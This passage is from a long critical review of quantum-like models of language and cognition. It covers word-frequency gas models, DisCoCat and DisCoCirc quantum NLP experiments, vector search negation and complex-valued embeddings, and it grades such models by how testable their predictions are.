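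To find evidence for the gas model over ordinary models of word frequency, researchers would need to fix each word's energy before counting the words. They could then fit A and B to some texts and predict the counts of individual words in others. The gas model would gain support if it predicted these counts better than Mandelbrot's and Simon's models do, without using more adjustable constants than they use.

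The gas model also predicts how much counts vary. At a level that holds m bosons on average, the standard deviation is √(m² + m), or slightly more than m. *Gulliver's Travels* contains 3,633 uses of "and", about 93 in every 2,655 words. If "and" behaved like a level in a Bose gas, roughly four in ten passages of that length would contain fewer than half the average number. That seems unlikely for such a common word and would be easy to check.

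Even if both predictions succeeded, they wouldn't show that words are quantum. Urn-like processes can produce the same variation, and any set of word counts has a classical probability model, because counting words is a single kind of measurement. Evidence for quantum structure would need to come from incompatible questions about the same text, and the theory would need to fix the interference term in advance. The claim that photons resemble concepts needs evidence from physics. Aerts and Beltran cite an experiment in which photons of different colours behaved as indistinguishable after the apparatus erased the information about their colour. Standard quantum theory also predicts this, so the conceptuality interpretation would need to predict a result that standard quantum theory doesn't.

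## Sentence meaning, search engines and complex-valued word vectors

Engineers also use quantum mathematics to build programs that search documents, answer questions or represent the meaning of a sentence. Such a program can work well even if neither language nor the mind has any quantum structure. Some researchers claim that language does have quantum structure, or that quantum computers will process language faster than ordinary computers. Both claims need evidence beyond a working program.

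### A verb as a table of numbers

Many language programs represent each word by a vector, which they can build by counting the word's neighbours in a large collection of texts. If "dog" occurs 6 times near "eat", 5 times near "sleep" and 7 times near "run", its vector is (6, 5, 7). The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add the vectors of its words, but then "the dog chases the mouse" and "the mouse chases the dog" have the same vector.

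*Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark, 2010) used grammar to solve this problem. In its model, now known as DisCoCat, a noun is still a vector. A verb that takes a subject and an object is a tensor, a table with one number for each combination of subject coordinate, object coordinate and sentence coordinate.

In a small example, nouns have the coordinates "large" and "small", and sentences have the coordinates "frightening" and "funny". This is the table for "chases":

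| Subject | Object | Frightening | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | 1 | 0 |
| Small | Large | 0 | 1 |
| Large | Large | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Small | Small | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Let "dog" be (0.8, 0.6) and "mouse" be (0, 1). The weight of each row is the subject's coordinate times the object's. For "the dog chases the mouse", the large-small row has weight 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the small-small row has weight 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the other two have weight zero. The sentence vector is

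0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) = (1.1, 0.3)

"The mouse chases the dog" gives (0.3, 1.1), so it is mostly funny. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, a common measure of similarity, is 0.51. It would be 1 for identical meanings.

The grammar determines which coordinates to multiply. A noun has type n and a sentence has type s. A verb like "chases" has type nʳ s nˡ, meaning that it needs a noun on each side to make a sentence. In n (nʳ s nˡ) n, the two nouns cancel the neighbouring parts of the verb's type, leaving s. For each cancellation, the program multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Every sentence is represented in the same space, whatever its structure, so the program can compare any two.

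These cancellations follow the same abstract rules by which quantum systems combine, and their diagrams resemble those for quantum teleportation. But the calculation only multiplies and adds real numbers, with no Born rule and no measurement that changes a state. Coecke and colleagues call a verb's tensor a "superposition", but in one of their examples "likes" is three-quarters "loves" and one-quarter "hates", so the weights, not their squares, add up to one.

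The 2010 paper left a practical implementation for later and contains no experiments with people. In 2011, Edward Grefenstette and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh tested an implementation by comparing its predictions with people's ratings of how similar phrases were. A test like this can show that grammar helps to predict the ratings, but it can't show that people understand sentences in a quantum-like way, because the model makes its predictions with ordinary arithmetic.

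### Ambiguous words and kinds of things

In 2015 Robin Piedeleu and colleagues extended DisCoCat by representing words with several meanings as density matrices. Suppose "bank" means a riverside half the time and a financial company the other half. If the vectors for the two senses are perpendicular, the density matrix has 0.5 and 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, like the one for the divided group of respondents in the opening section.

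The word "muddy" might fit the riverside sense with probability 0.9 and the financial sense with probability 0.1. Multiplying these by the original weights and rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1 for "muddy bank". This is Bayes' rule applied to a list of dictionary senses. The matrix holds more information than such a list only when the senses overlap, as they do for "newspaper", which can mean the printed object or the company that publishes it.

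Density matrices can also represent the relation "is a kind of", which similarity can't represent because similarity is the same in both directions. Dea Bankova and colleagues treat a general word as a mixture of more specific ones. If "animal" is 0.5 dog, 0.3 cat and 0.2 horse, we can subtract up to 0.5 of "dog" from it before a weight becomes negative, so a dog is a kind of animal to degree 0.5. We can't subtract any of "animal" from "dog" without giving "cat" and "horse" negative weights, so an animal is not a kind of dog.

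The same calculation makes a horse a kind of animal only to degree 0.2, although horses are just as much animals as dogs are. The degree partly measures each kind's share of the mixture. If the kinds are perpendicular, as in this example, an ordinary probability distribution can replace the matrix.

### Sentences on an IBM quantum computer

Tensors quickly become very large. If nouns and sentences have 300 coordinates each, a verb with a subject and an object needs 300 × 300 × 300 = 27 million numbers. A quantum computer seems to solve this problem, because the state of q qubits, its basic units of memory, has 2^q amplitudes. Nine qubits are enough for a noun and 27 for a verb. *How to make qubits speak* (2021) calls this approach "quantum-native" and argues that simulating it on an ordinary computer would require exponentially large computing resources.

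However, describing an arbitrary state of 27 qubits takes even more numbers than the verb's table contains. Practical models therefore give each word a short quantum circuit with a few adjustable angles, and such a circuit can produce only a small fraction of the possible states.

In *QNLP in Practice*, Lorenz, Pearson and colleagues (2021) trained two such models on a five-qubit IBM machine. One sorted sentences by topic, either food ("chef prepares delicious meal") or information technology ("skillful programmer creates software"). The other sorted phrases by whether the noun before "that" was the subject of the verb ("device that detects planets") or its object ("device that observatory has").

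| Task | Examples | Adjustable angles | Errors on test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food or technology | 130 | 40 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) |
| Subject or object | 105 | 168 | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |

Lorenz and colleagues did not aim to show a quantum advantage, which they thought was not yet possible. They compared the machine only with noise-free simulations of the same circuits, not with a conventional text classifier. The simulations had average errors of 20.2% and 27.7%.

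Neither task needs a quantum computer. The first uses only 17 different words, and "meal" or "software" is enough to identify the topic. In the second, the grammatical type of "that" depends on whether the noun is the subject or the object, so whoever built the circuit already had to know the answer. The model then had to recover it from the circuit's wiring.

The method also scales badly. The circuit for "person prepares tasty dinner" has five qubits, and a run counts only if four of them give the result 0. If each did so independently half the time, 512 of the 8,192 runs would count. If 20 qubits had to give 0, usually no runs would count. According to *Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (2024), algorithms of this kind may need exponential time in the worst case, which would cancel any advantage from storing large tensors in a few qubits.

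### Stories with thirty people

DisCoCirc, a successor to DisCoCat, represents a whole text as a circuit. Each person in a story has a wire, and each sentence is an operation on the wires of the people it mentions. *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing* (Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues, 2024) uses one qubit per wire. In its simpler stories, people walk north or south, turn around, follow one another, or walk the opposite way to someone else. The question about each story is whether two of the people end up going the same way.

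They trained the model in simulation on stories with up to eight people, and it answered every question correctly in longer simulated stories with up to 20. They then ran 369 stories with 9 to 30 people on H1-1, a 20-qubit trapped-ion quantum computer, and found no significant drop in accuracy as the number of people grew. In a harder version with four directions, the simulated model was right more than 80% of the time.

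They compared it with GPT-4 and two small networks they trained themselves, a transformer (the design behind today's chatbots) and an LSTM (an older type). These three conventional models did no better than guessing on stories with 9 to 20 people. *Quantum Compositional NLP for Arabic* (2026) cites this result as evidence of a "measurable advantage" for quantum models, but Duneau and colleagues say in an appendix that a fair direct comparison is not possible.

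The quantum model had considerable advantages. It treated everybody as the same word, "person", while the two small networks had to learn 30 names. Duneau and colleagues also built in the rule that going in the opposite direction to someone means following them and then turning around. The small networks were right only about two-thirds of the time even on the two-direction stories they were trained on, so they had not learned the task. The GPT-4 test, with stories submitted in batches of 50, dates from April 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

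Duneau and colleagues say that evaluating ever larger stories would eventually require a quantum computer. That is true of the circuits their model learned. For 30 people, a direct simulation would have to store 2^62 numbers, or about 4.6 billion billion. But they also describe a perfect model for the same stories, which they built by hand, and it works like this:

1. Write 0 for a person walking north and 1 for a person walking south.
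2. When someone turns around, change their number to the other one.
3. When Bob follows Alice, copy her number to him.
4. At the end, compare the two people's numbers.

The learned circuits are hard to simulate, but an ordinary computer can easily answer the same question using 30 bits of memory, in time proportional to the length of the story.

The more convincing result is that researchers could see how the model worked. Its rotation for "turns around" was slightly off, so turning around 30 times had almost the same effect as turning around once. In the four-direction version, a single qubit could not distinguish four directions, and the model had merged north with west and south with east. It still scored well because few stories ended with people at right angles to each other. This kind of inspection depends on a separate part for each word, and those parts could just as well be classical.

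### The same structure without qubits

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) provides the comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. Duneau built some DisCoCirc models from small neural networks and others from simulated quantum circuits, and trained both kinds on stories about people moving between rooms. The two kinds scored within 5% of each other on longer stories and on stories with synonyms. On new combinations of familiar words, the quantum models scored above 0.6, compared with at most 0.5 for the neural networks. This score combines training accuracy with how well that accuracy holds up on new stories.

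So most of the success came from following the structure of the text. The difference on new combinations might be a real benefit of quantum circuits, but Duneau checked how much results varied between training samples only for the longer stories. When asked whether Andrew was in the park, the quantum model tended to answer whether anybody was.

*Mu-DisCoCat* (Abbaszadeh, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used sentence circuits to match captions such as "cube left of cone" with images, and tested the model on new combinations of familiar shapes and relations. A version with 210 adjustable parameters chose correctly 73% of the time in simulation. A classical comparison model with 151.5 million parameters, based on OpenAI's image-text matching model CLIP, scored 50%, which is chance.

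Two larger quantum versions scored only 55% and 50%. The best quantum version scored 86%, but it received a list of the shapes and their positions instead of features extracted from the image. Abbaszadeh and colleagues warn that the comparison with CLIP is not matched for number of parameters and is not evidence of a quantum advantage. Comparison with a small classical model that has the same grammatical structure would be a better test.

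They also ran the trained circuits on IBM's Marrakesh processor. The average similarity was 0.395 for matching captions and 0.312 for mismatched ones. The standard deviation in each group was 0.086, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

Other recent studies have looked at whether quantum models can use fewer parameters than classical ones. In *Quantum NLP models on Natural Language Inference* (2025), quantum models trained on 100 examples did about as well as transformers with far more parameters. This shows that the task needs few parameters, but a small classical model might do as well. *Parameter-Efficient Quantum NLP for Paraphrase Detection* (2026) reports that, over ten training runs, a quantum model was more accurate than a classical network of roughly equal size, but says the difference would probably shrink if the sizes matched exactly.

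The results are worse when a quantum model has to predict ordinary text. *Trainable Quantum-Native Language Models* (2026) tested several quantum models on predicting *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* one character at a time, with hypotheses recorded in advance. All of them did clearly worse than a classical model that only counts how often each character follows the previous three, which had a prediction error of 1.51.

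*Efficient Generation of Parameterised Quantum Circuits from Large Texts* (2025) extends lambeq, a widely used toolkit, from single sentences to long texts, which makes larger experiments possible. But better software won't settle whether quantum computers have an advantage. To show one, researchers would need a useful language task that a quantum computer does faster or more accurately than the best classical program, not just a circuit that is hard to simulate.

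### Searching for rocks without the bands

The 2003 search system by Widdows and Peters, mentioned in the opening section, needs no quantum computer. Someone who wants to read about stones might search for "rock NOT band". A conventional search engine can remove documents containing the word "band", but an article about guitar solos may not contain it. Widdows instead removed the part of the query that points in the direction of the unwanted word:

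a NOT b = a − (a·b / b·b) b

Here a·b is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Let the two coordinates be "music" and "geology", with "rock" at (0.8, 0.6) and "band" at (1, 0). The inner product of "rock" and "band" is 0.8, so the formula gives (0.8, 0.6) − 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.6). Rescaled to length one, the new query is (0, 1).

| Document | Vector | Match with "rock" | Match with "rock NOT band" |
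|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar solos | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Granite | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The article on granite now comes first, even if neither article contains the word "band". Widdows found that this method removed synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word better than filtering out the word itself.

Quantum logic defines "not b" in the same way, as everything perpendicular to b. It also treats "band or concert" as the whole plane through both vectors, including directions that match neither word well. Excluding both words therefore excludes the whole plane, which in this two-dimensional example would leave nothing of the query. Real systems have hundreds of dimensions, but a long list of exclusions can still remove meanings that the user wanted to keep.

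The formula is a standard step in linear algebra and uses only real numbers, so there is no phase to interpret. It is also not meant to describe how people understand "not". DisCoCat instead represents the "not" in "John does not like Mary" as a swap of the sentence's coordinates for true and false, which search terms don't have. Researchers still use projection to remove unwanted directions from word vectors, for example to reduce gender bias, usually without mentioning quantum theory.

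### Phrases in a density matrix

A search engine also has to distinguish a phrase from its separate words. In 2013 Alessandro Sordoni, Jian-Yun Nie and Yoshua Bengio represented each document by a density matrix. Every word had its own axis, and a phrase was a superposition of its words. They ranked documents by how closely each document's density matrix matched the query's.

Take one document that contains only the phrase "computer architecture" and another that contains the two words equally often but never together. With one axis for each word, the phrase lies at (0.707, 0.707), and the density matrices are:

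| Document | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate words | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

Each single word has a probability of 0.5 in both documents. Only the off-diagonal entries show that the first document contains the phrase. Without phrases, the matrix is diagonal and the model becomes an ordinary one that counts words.

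Sordoni and colleagues reported that their model significantly outperformed a strong word-counting model and also did better than a model that also used phrases. Their approach doesn't require a separate decision about how much a matching phrase should count compared with matching words. But the weights in a phrase are real numbers, and a classical model can store the same information by counting phrases. Search has since moved largely to neural networks that learn vectors for whole passages, so the 2013 scores are mainly of historical interest.

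### Complex numbers and fair comparisons

Later models gave words complex coordinates, each with a size and a phase. Li, Wang and Melucci (2019) used them in CNM, a network that matches questions with answers. CNM performed about as well as strong conventional networks on two data sets, and its complex word vectors worked better than real-valued ones.

A complex coordinate contains two real numbers, so a complex vector has twice as many adjustable numbers as a real vector with the same number of coordinates. A fair comparison has to give both models the same number of parameters. Chen, Pan and Dong (2020), in *Quantum Language Model with Entanglement Embedding for Question Answering*, tried to do this by increasing the real model's coordinates per word from 8 to 16. The complex model still did better over ten runs. But to keep the total number of parameters similar, they also halved another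 of the real model's settings, from 3,000 to 1,500, which may have weakened it.

*A Survey of Quantum-Cognitively Inspired Sentiment Analysis Models* (2023) reports that most of the papers it covers found that complex-valued models beat real-valued models that had twice as many coordinates. This is evidence for using complex numbers, but researchers introducing a complex-valued model have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rival. *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) notes that in other studies real-valued networks performed as well as complex-valued ones once they had as many parameters.

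In *Learning Complex Word Embeddings in Classical and Quantum Spaces*, Harvey, Clark and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison. They trained complex vectors for more than 400,000 words on 3.8 billion words of text, then fitted a small quantum circuit to each word. With comparable numbers of parameters, the vectors from these circuits matched human ratings of word similarity as well as ordinary real vectors did, but no better. Training the circuits directly on text tended to make them worse.

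*iFairy* (2025) seems to make a stronger case for complex numbers. It describes a complex-valued language model with 700 million parameters. The model's average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 10.08, compared with 12.33 for a real-valued model of similar size. The comparison may not be fair, depending on how the parameters are counted. If each complex number counts as one parameter, the complex model has 1.4 billion adjustable real numbers, about twice as many as the real-valued model. Even if the comparison is fair, the result is only about network design, because it doesn't depend on how people think.

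### What a phase stands for

In most of these models, training sets the phases to whatever values improve the score. Describing the model's parts in quantum terms doesn't determine what phase "bank" should have, so nobody can check whether the value is right.

*Encoding word order in complex embeddings* (2019) is an exception, because the phase represents a word's position. Each coordinate of a word is

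r e^{i(ωp + θ)}

where p is the word's position, r is the size of the coordinate, θ is the starting phase and ω is the angle by which the phase turns at each step. If ω is 30 degrees for two words that are three places apart, their phases differ by 90 degrees plus any difference in their starting phases. This remains true wherever the pair occurs in the sentence. Anyone can check this by moving the words.

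The method did better than earlier ways of marking position at text classification, translation and language modelling. Some of the gain could have come from extra parameters, since each coordinate has three numbers (r, ω and θ) instead of one. But many current language models use a related method, rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of real numbers by angles that depend on position. The angles follow a fixed formula, so they add no trained parameters. Phase is therefore useful for word order even without extra parameters, but this use involves no superposition of meanings and no Born rule.

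*The Quantum Shortcut* (2026) gives phase a role closer to the one it has in quantum theory. A model processing an ambiguous sentence keeps both interpretations and shifts their relative phase as more text arrives, so that the wrong one cancels out and the right one grows stronger. Earlier work had proved that, for some tasks of this kind, a complex-valued model needs only N coordinates where a real-valued model needs on the order of N².

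The proof compares a complex model, which squares its amplitudes, with a real model that doesn't. A real model with 2N coordinates could store each complex number as a pair and apply the same squaring, so the saving comes from the squaring, not the complex numbers.

Researchers could still test whether a trained model uses phase in this way. They could take sentences with "bank", change only the relative phase of the model's two interpretations, and see whether the model switches from the river meaning to the money meaning at the angle where, according to the theory, the river meaning should cancel.

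## How to tell a predictive model from a descriptive analogy

Some of the complaints about prediction come from inside the field. Introducing a collection of papers on the subject, Surov, Haven and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive modeling of cognition and behavior on quantum principles*, wrote that many quantum-inspired models fit experimental results afterwards but fail to forecast them. A quantum-like model can succeed to four different degrees:

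1. Redescription: the model puts the results into quantum vocabulary, and could have done so whatever the results had been.
2. Fit: researchers adjust the model's free quantities until it matches the data. Some data would not have fitted, but the model gives little idea in advance of what to expect.
3. Constraint: the model rules out some results whatever values its free quantities take.
4. Distinctive constraint: the data obey the constraint, and serious classical rivals do not predict it.

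A theory can make a prediction without adjustable parameters that other theories also make. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that quantum decision theory accounts, without adjustable parameters, for how often people reverse a risky choice when they make it a second time. But anyone who chooses independently each time, with the same probability p of picking a given option, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.7, the reversal rate is 42%, whether p comes from quantum theory or from a weighted coin.

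None of the earlier cases amounts to a distinctive constraint:

| Section | Model | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question order in opinion polls | Projection | Constraint | Most polls satisfy the QQ equality, but repeat-choice models also predict it |
| Asking the same question again | Quantum instruments | Fit | The modeller chooses how each answer changes the state, so the QQ equality may hold or fail |
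| The Linda problem | Two projections in a row | Constraint | A conjunction can't exceed the part judged first, but some ratings exceed both parts |
| Gambles, the prisoner's dilemma and judgements that unfold over time | Interference in choices | Fit | Adjustable numbers set the size and direction of the interference |
| Gambles, the prisoner's dilemma and judgements that unfold over time | Quantum walks | Constraint | Preferences oscillate, which the usual Markov walk rules out, but a classical model of cycling attention might do as well |
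| Membership in combined concepts | Superposed concepts | Fit | Each item has its own angle and mixing weight |
| Bell tests on concept combinations | Entangled measurements | Redescription | New directions for each context can match any results |
| Tests on ambiguous phrases and large language models | Contextuality in text | Redescription | Words change meaning with context, and a language model's program is already a classical model of its answers |
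| Word counts and Bose-Einstein statistics | Words as a quantum gas | Fit | Two or three constants fit each text, and the word energies come from the counts themselves |
| Sentence meaning, search engines and complex-valued word vectors | Sentence circuits and word vectors | Redescription | The programs may work well, but that doesn't test whether meaning has quantum structure |

The grade measures how easily data could contradict a model, not how well the model has performed. The quantum-like model of two-stage gambles is only a fit, but it outperformed two competing models with the same number of parameters in a comparison that penalised flexibility. It therefore has better support than a model that imposes a constraint the data contradict.

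### Counting what a model can fit

A poll that asks two yes-no questions in both orders gives eight proportions. The four in each order add up to one, so six are independent. The more adjustable numbers a model has, the less such a poll can contradict it:

| Model | Adjustable numbers | What the poll could contradict |
|---|---|---|
| One line per answer, real numbers | 2 | The Grand Reciprocity equations, and a further relation between the angles |
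| One line per answer, complex numbers | 3 | The Grand Reciprocity equations |
| Minimal repeat-choice model | 4 | That each mixed pair of answers is equally common in both orders |
| Projection onto subspaces of any size | 5 | The QQ equality |
| Classical record of the last answer | 6 | Nothing |
| General quantum instrument | 6 or more | Nothing |

The count for the projection model is five because its predictions for the poll depend only on the average values of A, B, ABA, BAB and AB + BA. This is true even if the model has hundreds of dimensions, and therefore thousands of coordinates.

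The minimal repeat-choice model, a classical model in which some people just repeat their first answer, has fewer adjustable numbers. It predicts that the share of each mixed pair of answers (yes to one question and no to the other) is the same in both question orders, which is a stricter test than the QQ equality. The model passes this test in the Clinton–Gore poll, where each share differed by only about two points between the orders, within sampling error, but it fails for polls with contrast effects.

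A classical model that records the previous answer needs three probabilities for each question, one for when it comes first, one for after a yes and one for after a no. These six probabilities can always be set to match the six independent proportions in the data exactly. A quantum instrument can copy this model with three perpendicular directions, one for each of the model's states. A classical model with a context variable and a general quantum instrument can therefore both reproduce any table of two successive answers, so a successful fit by either is no evidence about how people think.

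Tull and Ozawa point out that most quantum-like models avoid this problem by restricting how an answer changes the state. The modeller's choice of projectors determines the change, which keeps the number of parameters down and makes the model testable.

In *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* (2013), Pothos and Busemeyer made the general case for quantum-like models and replied to commentators. Asked whether these models are more flexible than classical ones, they pointed to two restrictions that don't apply to classical models. One is reciprocity, from which the Grand Reciprocity equations follow. They said that tests on question order had upheld reciprocity "with surprising accuracy", but what those tests had upheld was the QQ equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues later found that most polls violate the Grand Reciprocity equations.

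The other restriction is double stochasticity. For two yes-no questions, the chance of a yes to the second after a yes to the first, plus the chance of a yes to the second after a no to the first, must equal one. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the chance of a yes to Gore was 0.92 after a yes to Clinton and 0.38 after a no, which add up to 1.30. A defender can reply that both restrictions apply only when each answer is a single line, and that real answers are larger subspaces. This avoids the conflict with the poll, but then neither restriction is evidence that the model is inflexible.

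### Choices to make before seeing the data

Counting parameters understates a quantum model's flexibility. Before calculating anything, the modeller has to decide which questions are incompatible, which one people consider first, how many dimensions the space has and what the initial state is. Ben Newell and colleagues noted in their 2013 commentary that these choices can determine even the direction of a predicted effect.

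The number of dimensions became an issue in an exchange over an experiment that Tentori and Crupi cited. Participants chose the most probable of three statements about K., a Russian woman: that she lives in New York, that she lives there and is an interpreter, or that she lives there and is not an interpreter. Of those who wrongly chose a conjunction, 70% chose the one with "interpreter". But few Russian women are interpreters, and most participants thought that a Russian woman in New York was probably not one. Tentori and Crupi showed that in this case the quantum-like account has to favour the conjunction with "not an interpreter".

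Pothos and Busemeyer replied that this proof assumed two dimensions. They gave a three-dimensional example in which "interpreter, then New York" has a probability of 0.0065 and "not an interpreter, then New York" has 0.0043. They denied that the number of dimensions is a free parameter, arguing that the content of a problem determines it. In this case, the state has to lie close to both "not an interpreter" and "not in New York", while "interpreter" and "New York" have to be fairly far apart, which is impossible in two dimensions.

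This is a fair reason for a third dimension, but it came after the two-dimensional model had failed. In the example, the same vectors also give "lives in New York" alone a probability of 0.019, higher than either conjunction, so the model no longer produces the conjunction fallacy. Pothos and Busemeyer called the example a toy demonstration. A rule for choosing the dimension would be more convincing if researchers wrote it down before applying it to new problems.

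The starting state is easier to settle in advance. Tentori and Crupi objected that a small shift in the state can make the fallacy disappear from the Linda problem. In the earlier numerical example, with "feminist" at 30 degrees and "bank teller" at 80, the state must move from 0 to beyond 30 degrees before the fallacy disappears. "Bank teller" then has a probability above 0.41, which is too high to fit the description of Linda. Pothos and Busemeyer correctly made essentially this reply.

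Researchers could also use the single judgements to predict the conjunction. If one group gives "feminist" a probability of 0.75 and "bank teller" 0.03, a model that uses a plane with real coordinates allows only two probabilities for "feminist, then bank teller": 0.31 if the lines representing the two descriptions are on the same side of the state, and 0.09 if they are on opposite sides. A second group could then judge the conjunction, and an average that matched neither value would count against the model.

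The same principle applies to judgments that change over time. In *Markov versus quantum dynamic models of belief change during evidence monitoring*, Busemeyer, Kvam and Pleskac (2019) had people watch evidence, rate a probability, then watch more evidence and rate it again. They varied the time intervals to test whether the first rating interfered with the second. The Markov model predicted no interference and the quantum model predicted some. With an experiment like this, researchers can also fit each model to the ratings at some intervals and use the same parameters to predict ratings at others.

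*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* recommends preregistering predictions about data not used to fit the model, and comparing models in a way that penalises flexibility. The classical model should be flexible in the same respects as the quantum-like one. If the quantum-like model lets an answer change the state, the classical model should too, with about as many parameters.

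Finally, researchers should say which result would refute which claim. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) does this well. It proposes that interpretation depends on a lasting, signed relation that people carry from one context to another. It also grants that a classical model with enough hidden variables can reproduce any single measurement. A classical program with such a relation would confirm the weaker version of the theory. The stronger version, that the quantum rules themselves limit what people do, depends on a prediction about the order in which people encounter things.

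### What complex numbers add

A complex number x + iy is a pair of real numbers with a special rule for multiplication. A complex space of dimension n can therefore be rewritten as a real space of dimension 2n. Each coordinate becomes a pair (x, y), and multiplying by i becomes a quarter turn of that pair. Lengths stay the same and projectors remain projectors, so every probability is unchanged. The only visible difference is that a plane now represents an answer that a line represented before.

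The mayor example in the opening section violates the law of total probability with real numbers alone, although Pothos and Busemeyer wrote that the need for complex spaces tends to arise when data violate that law. Complex numbers make a difference only when something limits the number of dimensions and there are enough questions to use up the freedom they bring.

A model might represent three yes-or-no questions, A, B and C, in a two-dimensional space, with one line per answer. If half the people who say yes to A then say yes to B, and half the people who say yes to B then say yes to C, a model with real numbers must put the yes lines for A and B 45 degrees apart, and likewise those for B and C. The yes lines for A and C then either coincide or are perpendicular, so the probability of a yes to C after a yes to A is 1 or 0. With complex numbers, that probability can be anything from 0 to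 1, depending on a phase.

If the observed figure were 0.5, it would refute the real plane and fit the complex one. But the phase would have been free to match any figure, so the fit would say little. It takes a fourth question to test the phase:

| Questions | Chances of a yes to one after a yes to another | Adjustable numbers, real plane | Adjustable numbers, complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
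| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 17 |

With four questions, the complex version has to produce six probabilities, one for each pair, from five parameters. This rules out some results that a classical model would allow, such as all six probabilities being 0.5. A phase estimated from some pairs of questions therefore constrains the probabilities for the others. No study of judgement described so far has used a phase in this way. In the membership models, each new item brings a new phase, so the number of phases grows as fast as the data.

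In the 2013 debate, Bruce MacLennan also proposed designing experiments to measure the minimum that quantum theory sets for the product of two questions' uncertainties. This minimum depends on the degree to which the questions fail to commute, and Pothos and Busemeyer welcomed the idea as a possible test for incompatibility. If the state and the projectors use only real numbers, however, the minimum is always zero. The proposal is therefore meaningful only for models that use complex numbers, and it needs a way to measure the minimum without assuming the model.

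### Whether shared axioms explain anything

Pothos and Busemeyer base much of their case on unification. They argue that a psychologist who explains errors by heuristics can add a new heuristic for each error, whereas the axioms of a probability theory limit every model built on them, whatever its details. Wang et al. (2013) also present quantum theory as a single principled framework for findings that otherwise look like separate paradoxes.

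The models share the quantum axioms, which impose limits such as the QQ equality, but little else. The account of the Linda problem adds a rule that people consider the more likely part first. The model of the prisoner's dilemma adds a link between beliefs and actions, and the models of combined concepts add a phase for each item. No angle or phase measured in one of these studies helps to predict the results of another.

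The guppy effect shows that the quantum models are only loosely unified. Hampton objected that the Linda model can't explain it. Pothos and Busemeyer replied that a guppy is a pet fish by definition, so the model can reproduce the effect trivially, and that Aerts had a less trivial model based on the same quantum principles. Two models with the same axioms but different assumptions are better than two unrelated heuristics, but they aren't yet a single explanation. Unification would mean, for instance, estimating the angle between "feminist" and "bank teller" from question order effects and using it to predict the size of the conjunction fallacy.

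In a 2013 commentary, Michael Lee and Wolf Vanpaemel criticized the whole approach, arguing that it stops psychologists from looking for causes. If a question about Gore sometimes leads to one opinion and sometimes to another, they argued, there must be some further factor, such as an earlier question about Clinton. They said that psychologists using a classical model add that factor and try to understand it, while those using a quantum-like model accept the probabilities without looking for a further explanation. They borrowed the physicist Edwin Jaynes's comparison of quantum theory to Orwell's Newspeak, a language that leaves people without words for certain questions.

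Pothos and Busemeyer answered that classical models of cognition also predict only probabilities, and that a quantum state changes deterministically between answers. This is a good reply. The mathematics doesn't prevent a researcher from finding out why two questions are 30 degrees apart rather than 60. Adding a factor isn't always progress either, because a context variable that nobody measures independently can be adjusted to fit any result.

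Lee and Vanpaemel made a stronger objection when they complained that the mathematics is precise but the psychology is vague. In the Linda problem, Pothos and Busemeyer describe the projection onto "feminist" as a kind of abstraction that loses some details about Linda, but they don't say which details or how anyone could check. Daniel Navarro and Ian Fuss similarly asked why some questions interfere with each other and others don't. Pothos and Busemeyer replied that order effects usually reveal incompatible questions, but this reply is circular in the way noted in the opening section.

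Bradley Love suggested treating a projection as a mental operation that takes time and has limited capacity, which would let researchers test the models with response times. If people judge "feminist bank teller" in two steps and "bank teller" in one, the conjunction should take longer to judge, and longer still for people doing another task at the same time. Other theories of the conjunction fallacy might predict this too, but the test would at least tie the mathematics to something measurable.

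One objection, from Newell and colleagues, was mistaken. They argued that each projection shortens the state vector, so after ten questions about whether particular presidents were honest, the vector would be close to zero, even if one of the presidents were Lincoln. Pothos and Busemeyer replied that the squared length is the probability that all ten are honest, which would also be small under classical probability. The probability that a respondent calls Lincoln honest after the earlier answers is calculated from the rescaled vector and can be high.

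Asking a question can change a person's mind, but that doesn't make quantum probability necessary. The most ambitious defence of quantum models is that it is unavoidable. Blutner and beim Graben (2013) treat a psychological test as an operation that changes a person's state. They argue that, under very general conditions, the properties such tests can reveal form a logical structure called an orthomodular lattice. The subspaces of a Hilbert space form a lattice of this kind, and Gleason's theorem then gives the Born rule. But ordinary classical logic is also an orthomodular lattice, and classical models can also change their state with each answer.

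Another commentary, *Uncertainty about the value of quantum probability for cognitive modeling* (2013), concluded that Pothos and Busemeyer had shown, at best, that quantum probability is a logical possibility with its own predictions. The QQ equality and later work on gambles have since strengthened the case. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether any of those predictions are unique to quantum-like models.

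### A test with the mayor

Tull and Ozawa describe a Bell test that could rule out a large class of classical models. A person makes two judgements at the same time, for example whether a video's sound is loud or far away and whether its picture is red or natural. There must be no signalling between the judgements, and the CHSH value must lie between 2 and the quantum maximum of 2.83. No experiment on combined concepts has met the no-signalling condition. Even if one did, a classical model could still fit the data if it let one judgement influence the other, as with the coin toss in the section on Bell tests.

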